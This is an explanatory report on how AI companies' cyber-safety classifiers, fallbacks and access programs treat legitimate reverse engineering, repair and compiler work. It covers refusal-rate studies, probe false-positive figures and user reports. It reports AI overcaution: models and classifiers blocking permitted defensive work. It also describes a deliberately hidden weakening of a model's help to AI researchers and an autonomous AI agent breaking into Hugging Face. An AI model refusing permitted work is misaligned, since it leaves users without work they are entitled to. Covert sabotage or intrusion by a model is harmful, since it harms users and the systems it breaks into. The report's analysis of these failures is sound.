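Sending a flagged request to a weaker model reduces the harm of a false alarm only if the user knows it has happened. In early 2026, OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, sent a request to GPT-5.2 if its monitors flagged it. A February 16 code change by Matin (2026) made Codex compare the model that answered with the one the user had chosen. If they differed because of a cyber check, Codex showed the user one warning per turn, with directions to Trusted Access. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), the response logs also included the model's name, and repeated flags could send all of the account's requests to the weaker model.

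OpenAI changed this with GPT-5.6. Codex ran an additional safety check while the user waited, and offered a retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI promised that this control would not switch models silently. A later version, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, mentions only a delay or a withheld answer, not the retry. OpenAI's troubleshooting advice for approved users still includes a message about routing to a fallback model, so the behavior seems to vary by product. API developers may instead get a "cyber_policy" error.

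Anthropic's fallback comes with a notice as well as the label on the answer. Users can turn off switching to the weaker model, in which case the conversation pauses so that they can edit the message. In the API, fallback is off unless the developer sets it up, and Anthropic responds to a blocked request with the standard HTTP success code, 200, plus a field giving the reason it stopped. A program that checks only the code could mistake a blocked request for an empty answer.

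Anthropic once hid a limit, though not on cybersecurity. When it released Fable 5 in June, it deliberately weakened the model's help with developing advanced AI models without telling users. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, and contrasted it with the visible switches for cybersecurity and biology. After an outcry, the company made the limit visible and apologized. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and ship sooner with few false positives.

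In reverse engineering, a deliberately poor answer would be worse than a refusal. Decompiled code offers little to check an answer against, so a technician given a deliberately poor reading of a laptop's battery check could not tell it from an ordinary mistake and might write the wrong bytes into the laptop. A refusal would delay the technician by an afternoon.

### Google's counterpart

Google has a similar but more restrictive program. In July 2026 it limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners without publishing its selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). On September 2 it launched the Fairwind Program with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and more than 650 partners. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) explains that the program gives priority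 to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms.

Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google currently names reverse engineering. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists it with malware analysis and authorized threat simulation as dual-use work that partners may do for defensive and academic research purposes. But the program has no route for individuals. Applications go through a Google Cloud account team, Google runs background checks on the organization, and partners may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams.

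### Four people and the published rules

None of the companies has published decisions on cases like the four below. The outcomes are inferences from the wording of the rules, and a reviewer could decide differently.

A hospital repair technician whose infusion pump rejects a replacement part might ask Claude to explain the check in the pump's firmware. The request involves no exploit and no search for vulnerabilities, so the default rules should allow it. If a classifier flags it anyway, the hospital has a reasonable case for Defense Access, because critical infrastructure operators may apply and health care commonly counts as critical infrastructure (Google's list includes it). The technician has a weaker case, because Anthropic advises organizations to give the tier only to security staff and employees doing "security or security-adjacent work". The outcome may therefore depend on the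 hospital's subscription. A Team plan gives access to every user automatically, while on an Enterprise plan an administrator has to assign it and may well follow Anthropic's advice to leave the technician out.

A technician at an independent repair company is worse off. The pump belongs to a customer, so the work falls outside Anthropic's definition of internal use. Anthropic's route for external use is for security services, which are not a repair shop's main business. OpenAI's wording better suits work on a customer's equipment, since the hospital can authorize the shop to analyze its pump, but the shop still has to describe the repair as defensive cybersecurity. That description fits a repair that fixes a flaw an intruder could use, but not one that only makes the pump accept a part.

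A developer wants a network card to work on Linux, but the manufacturer supplies only a Windows driver. The developer decompiles that driver to see which commands it sends to the card. Anthropic's Defense Access is open to open-source maintainers, so the maintainer of an open-source driver project could apply. Driver work doesn't fit the program, however, because the application asks for a description of security work and the tier unlocks tasks like malware analysis and vulnerability triage. A reviewer might accept a maintainer who also handles the project's security reports, and the access would then help with the driver too. An employee writing a proprietary driver would not have that option. The developer owns the card, but OpenAI's program also requires a defensive purpose, and an individual would need a hardware security key just to find out whether Blue helps with the task.

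**A game archivist** wants to get a 1990s game running again after its publisher has closed. The default rules suit this work better than the access programs do. Anthropic places game modding outside the scope of its cyber classifiers, so a block would be an error by the company's own standard. The archivist could use the "Send feedback" button or reword the request. Verification offers little, because an archive can register as a nonprofit but can't honestly describe its work as security. OpenAI also requires use of Daybreak to be lawful and authorized. Owning a disc does not include permission to bypass its encryption, so even an approved archivist could be outside the terms. This problem would not arise for a game with no access control.

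A malware analyst fits these programs almost perfectly, since Anthropic's Defense Access, Daybreak Blue and Google's program all list malware analysis. Verification is still useful because Anthropic warned in October that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on the general models, even though it counts reverse engineering malware as benign. Ownership rules written for ordinary software are an awkward fit for malware, since no criminal gives permission to analyze a virus. The sensible reading is that permission must come from the owner of the infected machine.

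The programs suit freelance analysts less well. A freelancer can get Defense Access as an individual, but that approval doesn't cover client work. To offer it as a managed service, the freelancer must submit a further application with the name and title of a company officer who signs off, which is awkward for a one-person company. OpenAI would let the freelancer analyze a client's files with the client's explicit permission, but with reduced refusals only on models up to GPT-6 Sol. If that model can't analyze a sample, the freelancer has to try Astra with standard safeguards or go back to Ghidra.

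## Measured refusal rates on defensive security work

A company's published rules show whom it intends to block, but not how often its systems block people by mistake. Measuring that requires a large set of requests known to be legitimate, and a student contest supplied one.

### A contest full of defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams keep live computer systems running while professional testers attack them. Every request came from the defending side, so in principle every refusal was a mistake. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models.

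The students' requests went to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each conversation had one request and one reply. The researchers counted 291 refusals, or 12.2 percent of requests. Claude refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 6.6 percent.

The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8 percent of requests about system hardening, which means tightening a computer's settings against attack. They refused 34.3 percent of requests about malware analysis, 22.7 percent about assessing vulnerabilities, 18.9 percent about responding to an intrusion and none about reading logs.

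Malware analysis is the category closest to reverse engineering, but it also includes other work. Campbell and colleagues sorted requests by keyword and put a request in this category if it contained "malware", "virus", "reverse engineer", "disassembl", "decompil" or a few similar terms. The pattern as printed would match a student's request to decompile a harmless driver, and also a request for help installing antivirus software. The 34.3 percent refusal rate therefore covers a mixture of tasks, and the researchers give no separate figure for reverse engineering.

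### How the researchers scored refusals

The researchers also used a program that searched each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm unable to" and counted any match as a refusal. The count included flat refusals, deflections and answers too vague to use. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary on Scale's website, instead describes the 12.2 percent as outright refusals and treats vague answers as additional.

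Some phrases on the list also occur in good answers. A helpful model might call a suspicious function in a malware sample "potentially malicious", and sound advice on hardening might warn that an open port "could be used for" remote logins. Good answers are easiest to mistake for refusals in the two categories with the highest refusal rates.

Three of the researchers checked the method by reading 200 replies. The program had marked 50 percent of them as refusals, while the readers counted 35 percent, and the two agreed on 80 percent of the replies. These figures imply that 65 of the 100 replies the program marked were real refusals, and that it missed 5 among the other 100.

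Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. That is uncertain, because unmarked replies outnumber marked ones by about seven to one in the full set. If the program also missed refusals in 5 percent of the unmarked replies, the misses would roughly cancel out the false marks. The overall rate may be about right, but the rates for single categories are much less reliable.

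### Security vocabulary and claims of permission

For the best-known result, the researchers listed eleven words associated with attacks, including "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "bypass". The models refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained at least one of these words and 11.2 percent of the rest, a ratio of 2.72.

Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent, but the groups contained different requests rather than two wordings of the same ones. The researchers also describe rewording refused requests to remove the offensive terms, but the only rewritten requests they give refusal rates for are those with claims of permission removed. The published percentages fit only one set of counts, in which 118 requests contained a listed word and the models refused 36 of them. The other 255 refusals, nearly nine in ten of the total, were for requests that contained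 none of the eleven words.

In a second analysis in the same paper, the researchers trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse, and graded them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used only the listed words and claims of permission scored 0.57, while one that used embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, scored 0.83. The models seem to have reacted more to what a request was about than to particular words. If so, a repairer can't expect to avoid a refusal by swapping "bypass" for something milder.

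The models refused 21.8 percent of students' requests that contained an authorization signal, such as "blue team" (the defending side) or "authorized", against 11.6 percent of requests without one. When the researchers had a model remove these signals but keep the technical content, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7 percent. This is better evidence than the vocabulary result because it compares two versions of the same request. The effect is still small in absolute terms. Judging by the percentages, somewhat more than a hundred requests contained a signal, so the drop amounts to about ten refusals. The most quoted figure, a 50 percent refusal rate when a claim of permission accompanied a listed word, represents five refusals in ten requests.

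The example in the paper is also more open to misuse than the contest setting suggests. A student asked Llama for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, every five seconds, to train competitors. Llama refused, but wrote an outline when the request no longer mentioned the competition try-out or the athletes. The student had a legitimate purpose, but an attacker would also find the tool useful, so the model's hesitation was understandable.

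A model can reasonably give little weight to users' claims that they have permission, since intruders make the same claims, but it is a mistake to treat those claims as evidence of guilt. Campbell proposes that permission reach the model as a signal from the system around it, where the user can't simply type it in. Verified-access programs do roughly this.

All three models date from 2024, and the study measured only what they wrote in reply. Its rates don't apply to the separate classifiers that screen newer models. Models have also changed since then, some becoming stricter and others more permissive. On security test cases in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones, according to Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts claims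 of authorization it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. A technician who mentions owning the device may therefore be more or less likely to get help, depending on the model.

### What laboratories publish about their classifiers

The most detailed figures for classifiers come from two papers about probes like the one in Anthropic's first stage. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their benign security requests included questions about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked and requests to check code for flaws. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) did similar work at Reflection AI, which develops the large model Beam. They report two settings, which flag at most 5 percent and at most 1 percent of difficult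 benign conversations during calibration.

| Probe | Wrongly flagged: ordinary coding | Wrongly flagged: benign security requests | Missed: harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, selected probe | 0.7% of prompts | 6.7% of single requests, 11.5% of longer conversations | 8.6% of single requests, 26.3% of longer conversations |
| Reflection AI, 5% setting | 0.56% of sessions | 5.7% of single requests | 21.3% of single requests |
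| Reflection AI, 1% setting | 0.09% of sessions | 2.0% of single requests | 32.4% of single requests |

The tests differ too much to rank the two probes, and some are small. Google's percentages for longer conversations are consistent with its probe flagging seven of only 61. But at comparable settings, both laboratories found that legitimate security questions were roughly ten times as likely as ordinary coding to trigger their probes.

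At Google the gap is partly deliberate. To choose the score at which the probe raises an alarm, Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 to a missed attack and 2 to a false alarm on a benign security request. They explain that real attacks are rare and that occasionally flagging legitimate security requests is acceptable. Google used these findings when it put probes into Gemini, though the weights in the live product may differ.

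Reflection AI took its 750 benign requests from a test that goes back to Meta's CyberSecEval 2 of 2024, which introduced a "false refusal rate" for security questions. A full language model can wrongly flag fewer of these requests than a probe does. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, given the same policy in its instructions, flagged 2.3 percent of them at the looser setting, though it also missed a few more of the harmful requests than the probe did. Developers like probes because they take far less computation to run on every word.

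Anthropic's classifier deliberately overblocks, which the company calls a safety margin, so a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this margin grew after the Amazon bypass, when Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more routine coding and debugging. The change burdened legitimate users while taking almost nothing away from attackers, because every other model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration exploit that had caused the alarm.

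On a sample of purely defensive sessions, Anthropic's later model Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less than Fable 5 but still more than Opus 5. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a launch figure for Fable 5 of more than 95 percent of sessions with no fallback to another model. That figure also covers the biology and other classifiers and counts correct blocks along with mistaken ones, so it is not a false-positive rate.

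A false-positive rate also depends on what the company considers harmful. When Anthropic tested the Opus 5 classifiers on searches for vulnerabilities, it scored them by its own split between source code and binaries, so blocking a binary search counts as a success. If the test included someone searching an old factory controller's binary for the bug that crashes it, that person would count as a caught attacker, and a classifier that scored better would block them more reliably. Anthropic counts malware analysis as benign, so blocks on it do count as errors, and the safety margin makes those errors more likely.

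### Why most blocks land on innocent people

An error rate of 1 percent sounds small. Whether it is small in practice depends on how many attackers there are to find.

A hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 90 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

- It blocks 90 of the 100 malicious requests.
- It blocks 1 percent of the 999,900 legitimate ones, which is 9,999.
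- The share of its blocks that are correct is 90 / (90 + 9,999), or about 0.9 percent.

More than 99 of every 100 blocks affect innocent people, even though the classifier judges about 99 percent of all requests correctly. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Even if the classifier caught every attacker, only 100 of its 10,099 blocks would be correct, which is still under 1 percent. It needs to raise fewer false alarms, and for half of its blocks to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one legitimate request in 11,000.

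A second classifier, of the kind Anthropic and OpenAI use, greatly reduces wrongful blocks. Suppose it rechecks every request the first one flagged, clears 95 percent of the legitimate ones and blocks 90 percent of the malicious ones. The service then blocks 81 attackers and about 500 others, so 14 percent of its blocks are correct.

The answer also depends on how many requests are malicious. If one request in 100 were malicious, the original classifier would block 9,000 attackers and 9,900 others, so nearly half of its blocks would be correct. A company might see a share like that on a narrow kind of request that attackers favor, which is a reason to set separate thresholds for different kinds of work.

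A block can be justified even if it stops far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. In the first example, the service stops about 111 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Most people would accept that if the malicious requests were for working exploits against hospital systems and the legitimate users still got an answer from a slightly older model. But if the 90 attackers only wanted a decompiled function explained, they could quickly get that from an open-weight model, and the block would inconvenience 9,999 people for little benefit.

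False alarms can also hurt security. OpenAI warns that they create a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem, in which human reviewers have so many flagged accounts to read that they reach the dangerous ones late.

False refusals also affect some people more than others. At Google's 6.7 percent rate for benign security requests, a person who sent 20 such requests in a day would have about a 75 percent chance of at least one block if errors were independent. They probably aren't. The requests in one project resemble each other, so some people will be blocked repeatedly while others never are. Long sessions, such as an agent reading Ghidra output for an afternoon, carry a similar risk. Alfano and colleagues point out that the probe scores every token, so a single false flag can interrupt hours of work.

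### The missing tests for repair and binaries

None of these studies reports a rate for repair, for making products work together or for preserving old software. The closest figures are for ordinary coding, which the two probes flagged less than 1 percent of the time, and security work, which they flagged 2 to 12 percent of the time. A request to explain a decompiled function looks partly like each. A request to get past the check in that function would probably be flagged at a rate toward the upper end of these figures. This is a guess, and it can't be used to estimate rates for Claude or GPT.

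The 2026 benchmarks that do use binaries measure capability, not refusal rates. SRE-Bench and Quesma's backdoor test score whether a model solves the task. Anthropic turned its safeguards off to measure what Mythos 5.1 could do, which is sensible for a capability test but means the results can't show overblocking.

The missing test would not be hard to run. Someone could compile a few hundred harmless firmware functions, ask a model to explain each one and then make a change a repairer might want, and count how often the service refused or switched models. An outsider could count Anthropic's switches because the company labels them.

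Irregular, the security firm that tested OpenAI's models, has proposed a way to use such numbers in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that bans by topic restrict legitimate defenders too much, and that a policy should judge a request's technical content instead of its stated intent. It would rate each request on five things: how much it contributes to an attack, how much harm the attack could do, how technically complex the work is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. For a decompiled battery check, anyone who reads the code can make a fair estimate of the first four, and the companies that run the models can count the fifth from their logs.

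## Reports of compilers, firmware and other low-level work being blocked

Nobody has published an error rate for blocks on compiler, firmware or file format work. The evidence comes from accounts by people who were blocked. The best accounts quote the message that appeared and describe a project that anyone can inspect, while the weakest are one-line entries in someone else's list.

### A compiler test that has to crash

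In *Compilers and AI 'cyber' defense*, Steve Klabnik, a programmer known for his work on the Rust language, describes going back to Rue, a small language whose compiler he is writing, to try the new models from OpenAI and Anthropic on it. He knew about the models' cyber limits but did not expect to run into them, because he doesn't do security work.

OpenAI's Sol stopped partway through with the notice "This content can't be shown". In the notice, OpenAI mentioned extra caution with cybersecurity requests and invited security professionals to apply for Trusted Access, with a link to the enterprise form. Klabnik typed "please continue" and got the same notice. He says the same thing happens with Anthropic's Fable, but he quotes no message from it.

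When he asked Sol for the reason, it called the block a false positive and pointed to the contents of the project. Rue's tests include fuzzers, which feed a program random input until it breaks, and code that reproduces old crashes. Sol thought one test an especially likely trigger. It writes one byte past the end of a block of memory, in a separate process with a memory checker attached, and it passes only if the process crashes. In C, the core of such a test is two lines:

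```c
char *p = malloc(8);   /* ask for 8 bytes, numbered 0 to 7 */
p[8] = 'x';            /* write a ninth; the checker must stop this */
```

If the process keeps running after the stray write, the checker isn't working. An exploit can begin with the same write, but its developer then works out what lies beyond the block and how to overwrite it with something useful.

Sol's explanation is a plausible guess, but the notice gave no reason and neither company has confirmed one. There is still a strong case that the block was a mistake, because Anthropic lists debugging among the uses that Fable 5's classifiers are not meant to block. Klabnik worries that such limits will keep individuals from making their software as robust as a large organization's.

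### Firmware, fuses and certificates in Claude Code

Flashing a device means writing firmware into its permanent memory. Some chips also contain eFuses, tiny fuses that a developer can burn only once, often to store a key or to make the chip reject unsigned firmware. A mistake with an eFuse is permanent, so developers have good reason to want a careful assistant.

yurukusa (2026), in *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?*, collects complaints from the public issue tracker of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. One of them, issue 64405, concerns firmware flashing and eFuse configuration. Users in this group of complaints saw either "This request triggered cyber-related safeguards" or a statement that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. Most of the trouble was with Opus models, and the same work passed more often on Sonnet.

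After the first block, harmless messages such as "ok" often triggered the safeguard again, and users had to start a new session. They lost the conversation and paid to rebuild it. Someone halfway through a batch of boards would also have to work out which fuses the agent had already burned. Another complaint in the collection came from an administrator whose routine audit had printed a 17,000-line blocklist into the conversation.

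yurukusa sells a monthly digest about Claude Code's problems, which is a reason to treat the collection's general claims with care. The issue numbers are at least specific enough for others to check.

A complaint from a newcomer to Zig, a young language for low-level programming, is harder to assess. In *Someone using Claude Code with Zig getting blocked?*, a thread on a Zig forum, the programmer describes asking for a change to a simple program that Claude had written in February. Claude Code cited cybersecurity policy and stopped the session without offering another model. The program's only connection with security was its use of certificates for authentication. A different codebase with similar authentication caused no trouble, but the Zig request failed again when the programmer retried it.

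The thread contains no evidence that Anthropic was blocking Zig on purpose, as the programmer wondered. Another user had just used Opus to write a Zig tool without being blocked, and the two codebases presumably differed in more than their language. Anthropic tightened its classifiers more than once in 2026, so the same code could have passed in February and been blocked later. This explanation is hard to test because the programmer did not name the model.

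### Binary formats and banned accounts in Codex

Vaughan's April list of common triggers in Codex includes "binary format parsing", which means reading a file according to its byte layout, as any image viewer does. Vaughan attributes the trigger to "reverse engineering signals" but gives no case, model or message for it, so the entry is weak evidence.

The specific complaint closest to low-level work came from someone in a machine-learning competition. A cyber-risk flag had interrupted their work with ONNX, a binary file format for trained neural networks. Another flagged user had only been rearranging interface code. OpenAI staff thanked that user and said the report would help them tune the classifier.

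Stronger evidence came in the autumn, when the technology site 404 Media gathered reports of blocked reverse engineering. Hobbyists had been using Reverse Engineer Anything, an MCP server for Claude Code and Codex, on the firmware of their smart TVs and the network protocols of their 3D printers. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (VPNLab, 2026) summarizes the reports. Claude Code users ran into "safety checks" when they asked it to decompile programs. Some Codex users received warnings or lost their OpenAI accounts for "cyber abuse", including one who had been reverse engineering Samsung TVs.

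The first reports of bans date from October 12. Two weeks later an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental", said that OpenAI allows reverse engineering with Codex, and promised a fix. This is the clearest admission by either company that its safeguards were catching ordinary reverse engineering. It also makes the second-hand story on Quesma's website, about a friend whose account was flagged, seem less like an isolated case. A ban harms the user far more than a blocked answer, because the user loses the tool for all other work too.

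The 404 Media report includes no comment from Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*, found no official ban on reverse engineering at either company. Claude Code's documentation describes the switch to Opus 4.8 but doesn't mention reverse engineering by name, so a hobbyist who reads it before starting on a TV would have no warning.

### Two faults at OpenAI

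Some blocks were unrelated to the difficulty of judging low-level code. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) describes a case from February 12, a week after OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex. A subscriber noticed that Codex had become slower in the afternoon and "got very different feeling", and switched on detailed logging. The log listed the answering model as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", the fallback for flagged requests, although the subscriber had received no message about the change.

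A bug had made OpenAI's system wrongly flag some users, and OpenAI appears to have fixed it soon afterward. A user in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quoted the company as first telling people to verify their identity to regain the model. The subscriber with the log had verified but reported that the problem came back. OpenAI also said it planned to add notices for rerouted users, and the code change of February 16 added them.

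The subscriber found the cause only by reading a log that most people never open. Other users on GPT-5.2 that week may have decided the new model was poor, and they would not appear in any count of complaints.

The other fault, in July, involved Guardian, a reviewer model that is separate from the cyber classifier and checks the actions a Codex agent proposes. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* that OpenAI shipped new instructions for Guardian on July 9, and it began to treat ordinary uploads of code to a user's own private repository as data theft. OpenAI restored the old instructions on July 13 and called the episode a "prompting regression" in its release notes.

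*Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a bug report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes a user asking for a single flag to be changed from true to false and getting the error "Request blocked by Anthropic's Usage Policy". According to the report, a request to write "Hello, world!" could fail the same way, and the error became more frequent as the user repeated the same prompt. Neither request looks like an attack, so either something was broken or Cursor was also sending material that the user did not see.

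### Security researchers and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, and security researchers were complaining within a day. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team, who said the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. The notice on flagged messages read that Fable's "safety measures flagged this message for cybersecurity or biology topics". Another researcher said that asking for a code review was enough to trigger the guardrails.

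Matt Suiche, who works at the AI security startup Tolmo, said that a request for secure code got the user moved to Opus 4.8 because the system misclassified good engineering as security work. He thought the safeguard reacted to keywords. He also defended Anthropic's caution, saying it is better to catch too many people at launch and relax the limits later.

Anthropic did not respond before the article appeared, but what it published after the model's June suspension helps explain both complaints. Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use, so the blocks Suiche described were errors by the company's own standard. It had knowingly accepted such errors, writing that it had expected the false positives from its safety margin to frustrate users. Palmiotti's example also makes sense, because the classifiers read more than typed messages and a security researcher's blog post may well contain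 exploit code.

Suiche's forecast was partly right, since Fable 5.1 blocked less defensive work than Fable 5 did, but complaints continued. *Fuck your AI safeguards* (Ounapuu, 2026), published on November 19, describes a developer asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product. Claude found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Ounapuu objected to having to hand over identity documents and wait days for permission to protect a service they were already responsible for.

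*Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the developer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU, and that the post does not name the Claude model involved. A week earlier, a new version of Anthropic's usage policy took effect. It says that its security section does not prohibit research or testing on systems the user owns or operates, and that being blocked is not in itself a violation. A developer can therefore follow the policy and still have an answer blocked.

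### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. It used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and keys, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes how the company investigated.

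The responders wanted AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, rebuild the timeline, find out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They started with leading models hosted by other companies, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code.

The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company. In its first account, Hugging Face did not name any model that had refused. Fortune (2026), citing a later account, reported that the team had begun with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work".

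This is better evidence than most of the individual complaints because an organization with a reputation to protect was describing its own emergency, and its task was plainly defensive. Anthropic lists both log analysis and incident response as benign uses. But neither account gives the prompts or error messages, so it isn't clear whether the models declined or a classifier blocked the requests.

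The episode also shows the limits of the open-weight alternative. GLM-5.2 is weak on binaries, though it could read a long log of commands. Hugging Face had the machines and staff to run a large model at short notice, but a small hospital with an intruder in its network probably would not. The company advises defenders to choose and test an open-weight model before they need it.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its findings to the providers. It did not know then which model the intruder had used. According to Fortune, OpenAI has since said that a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible.

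### What the blocked tasks have in common

Low-level programmers and attackers both work directly with memory, bytes and startup code, so many of the reported tasks resemble something that Anthropic wants to stop. The right-hand column below comes from Anthropic's description of Fable 5's classifiers. The pairings are inferences, and some of the reports concern other models.

| Task in the report | Nearest activity that Anthropic aims to block |
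|---|---|
| Writing past a block of memory to test a compiler (Klabnik) | Exploit development, including memory-corruption work |
| Flashing boards and burning eFuses (yurukusa) | Bootkits and hardware-level implants |
| Changing a program that authenticates with certificates (Zig forum thread) | Authentication bypasses |
| Reading an intruder's commands from a log (Hugging Face) | Malware and covert control channels |
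| Looking for flaws in one's own product (Ounapuu) | Finding flaws that other widely available models would miss |

The two activities in each pair differ mostly in ownership or purpose. Tests are especially easy to mistake for attacks, because a good test of a safety feature has to do the unsafe thing and check that the feature catches it.

Suiche suspected that keywords triggered the blocks, and Vaughan thinks the Codex classifier reacts to combinations of terms such as "token", "payload" and "HMAC" (a method for checking that a message is genuine). Campbell and colleagues' contest data are evidence against this, but they cover only refusals by older models, so the question is open.

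yurukusa and Vaughan both believe that a classifier grows more sensitive as security-related text piles up in a session. The stuck sessions don't require that. The text that set off the first block stays in the conversation, so a classifier of constant strictness would keep finding it.

The companies have confirmed much less. Anthropic has acknowledged that it overblocks on purpose. OpenAI's engineer confirmed that the reverse engineering blocks were mostly unintended but did not explain what caused them. Neither company has said publicly which feature of a compiler test or a firmware session triggers a block.

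### What such reports can and cannot establish

A well-documented report can prove that a harmless task was blocked, but it can't show how often this happens. Complaints about Claude Code's usage-policy blocks rose from two or three a month in mid-2025 to more than 30 in April 2026, according to a count from The Register that both yurukusa and SC Media repeat. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the number of sessions, so outsiders can't tell whether 30 complaints is a high rate or a negligible one. The rise could reflect the new classifier that came with Opus 4.7, a growing number of users, or more people learning where to complain.

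The count is also broader than cybersecurity. SC Media's examples include computational biology and prompts written in Russian.

The people who write these reports are not typical users. Someone whose firmware session went smoothly has no reason to post about it, so blocks look more common than they are. But some blocks also go unreported, since a hospital technician who gives up and phones the manufacturer will not open an issue on a programmers' website. Ounapuu's post got more than 500 points on the discussion site Hacker News, which shows that many readers were sympathetic, but not how many had been blocked.

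Readers also can't verify much of what these reports say. An intruder could complain about a false positive in the same terms as an honest administrator, and the company usually can't respond publicly without revealing what the user sent. Klabnik's account is easier to trust than most because his project is open to inspection.

A report can go out of date within days. OpenAI had fixed the fault behind July's Guardian complaints by August, so those complaints are not evidence about Codex that month. OpenAI applies different safeguards in its API and in Codex, so a block in one is weak evidence of a block in the other.

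The companies ask for reports of false alarms, and those reports include the account and the conversation. The companies could therefore sort these reports by type of work and publish how many they accepted as mistakes. Such a figure for firmware or compilers would be more useful than many more forum posts.

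## Medical device repair and the US exemption rulemaking

The US Congress banned the breaking of digital locks to stop piracy, but the ban also caught people who only wanted to fix a machine. For more than twenty years, US copyright officials have corrected for this by taking evidence every three years about whom the ban is hurting, then publishing a list of exemptions with their reasons. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a similar public procedure for people its classifiers block. This section follows the exemption for medical device repair because manufacturers have fought it ever since independent repairers first asked for it.

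### The ban on breaking locks

Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Copyright protects a scanner's software as well as a film, so the measure can be the password on the scanner's service menu or the encryption on a film disc.

Breaking the lock is itself the violation, so a technician who only wants to read an error log can break the law by getting past the password, even if copyright law would have allowed everything the technician did next.

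The statute has permanent exemptions, including ones for encryption research and nonprofit libraries. For other cases, Congress let the Librarian of Congress adopt exemptions that last three years. The Librarian has no power over the separate ban on supplying circumvention tools, so a technician with permission to break a lock may have nowhere to buy a tool to do it.

Anyone who wants an exemption must show that the intended use would not infringe copyright, and that the ban is hindering that use or probably will within three years. The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. The Librarian also weighs the effects on the availability of works, on archives and education, on criticism and research, and on the market for the works, along with any other factor the Librarian considers appropriate. The statute does not list patient safety, so it can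 be considered only as one of those other factors.

### How the three-year cycle works

The tenth cycle began in June 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office explains the procedure in *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) and gives the later dates in *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 9, 2026 | The Copyright Office invites petitions |
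| August 24, 2026 | Petitions are due, both for new exemptions and for renewals |
| September 28, 2026 | Comments on the renewal petitions are due |
| October 28, 2026 | The Office announces which exemptions it expects to renew and sorts the other requests into classes |
| December 7, 2026 | First comments are due, from supporters and neutral parties |
| February 22, 2027 | Opponents' comments are due |
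| March 22, 2027 | Replies are due, from supporters and neutral parties |
| Spring 2027 | The Office holds online hearings on points the written record leaves unclear |
| By October 2027 | The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, consults the Commerce Department and recommends exemptions |
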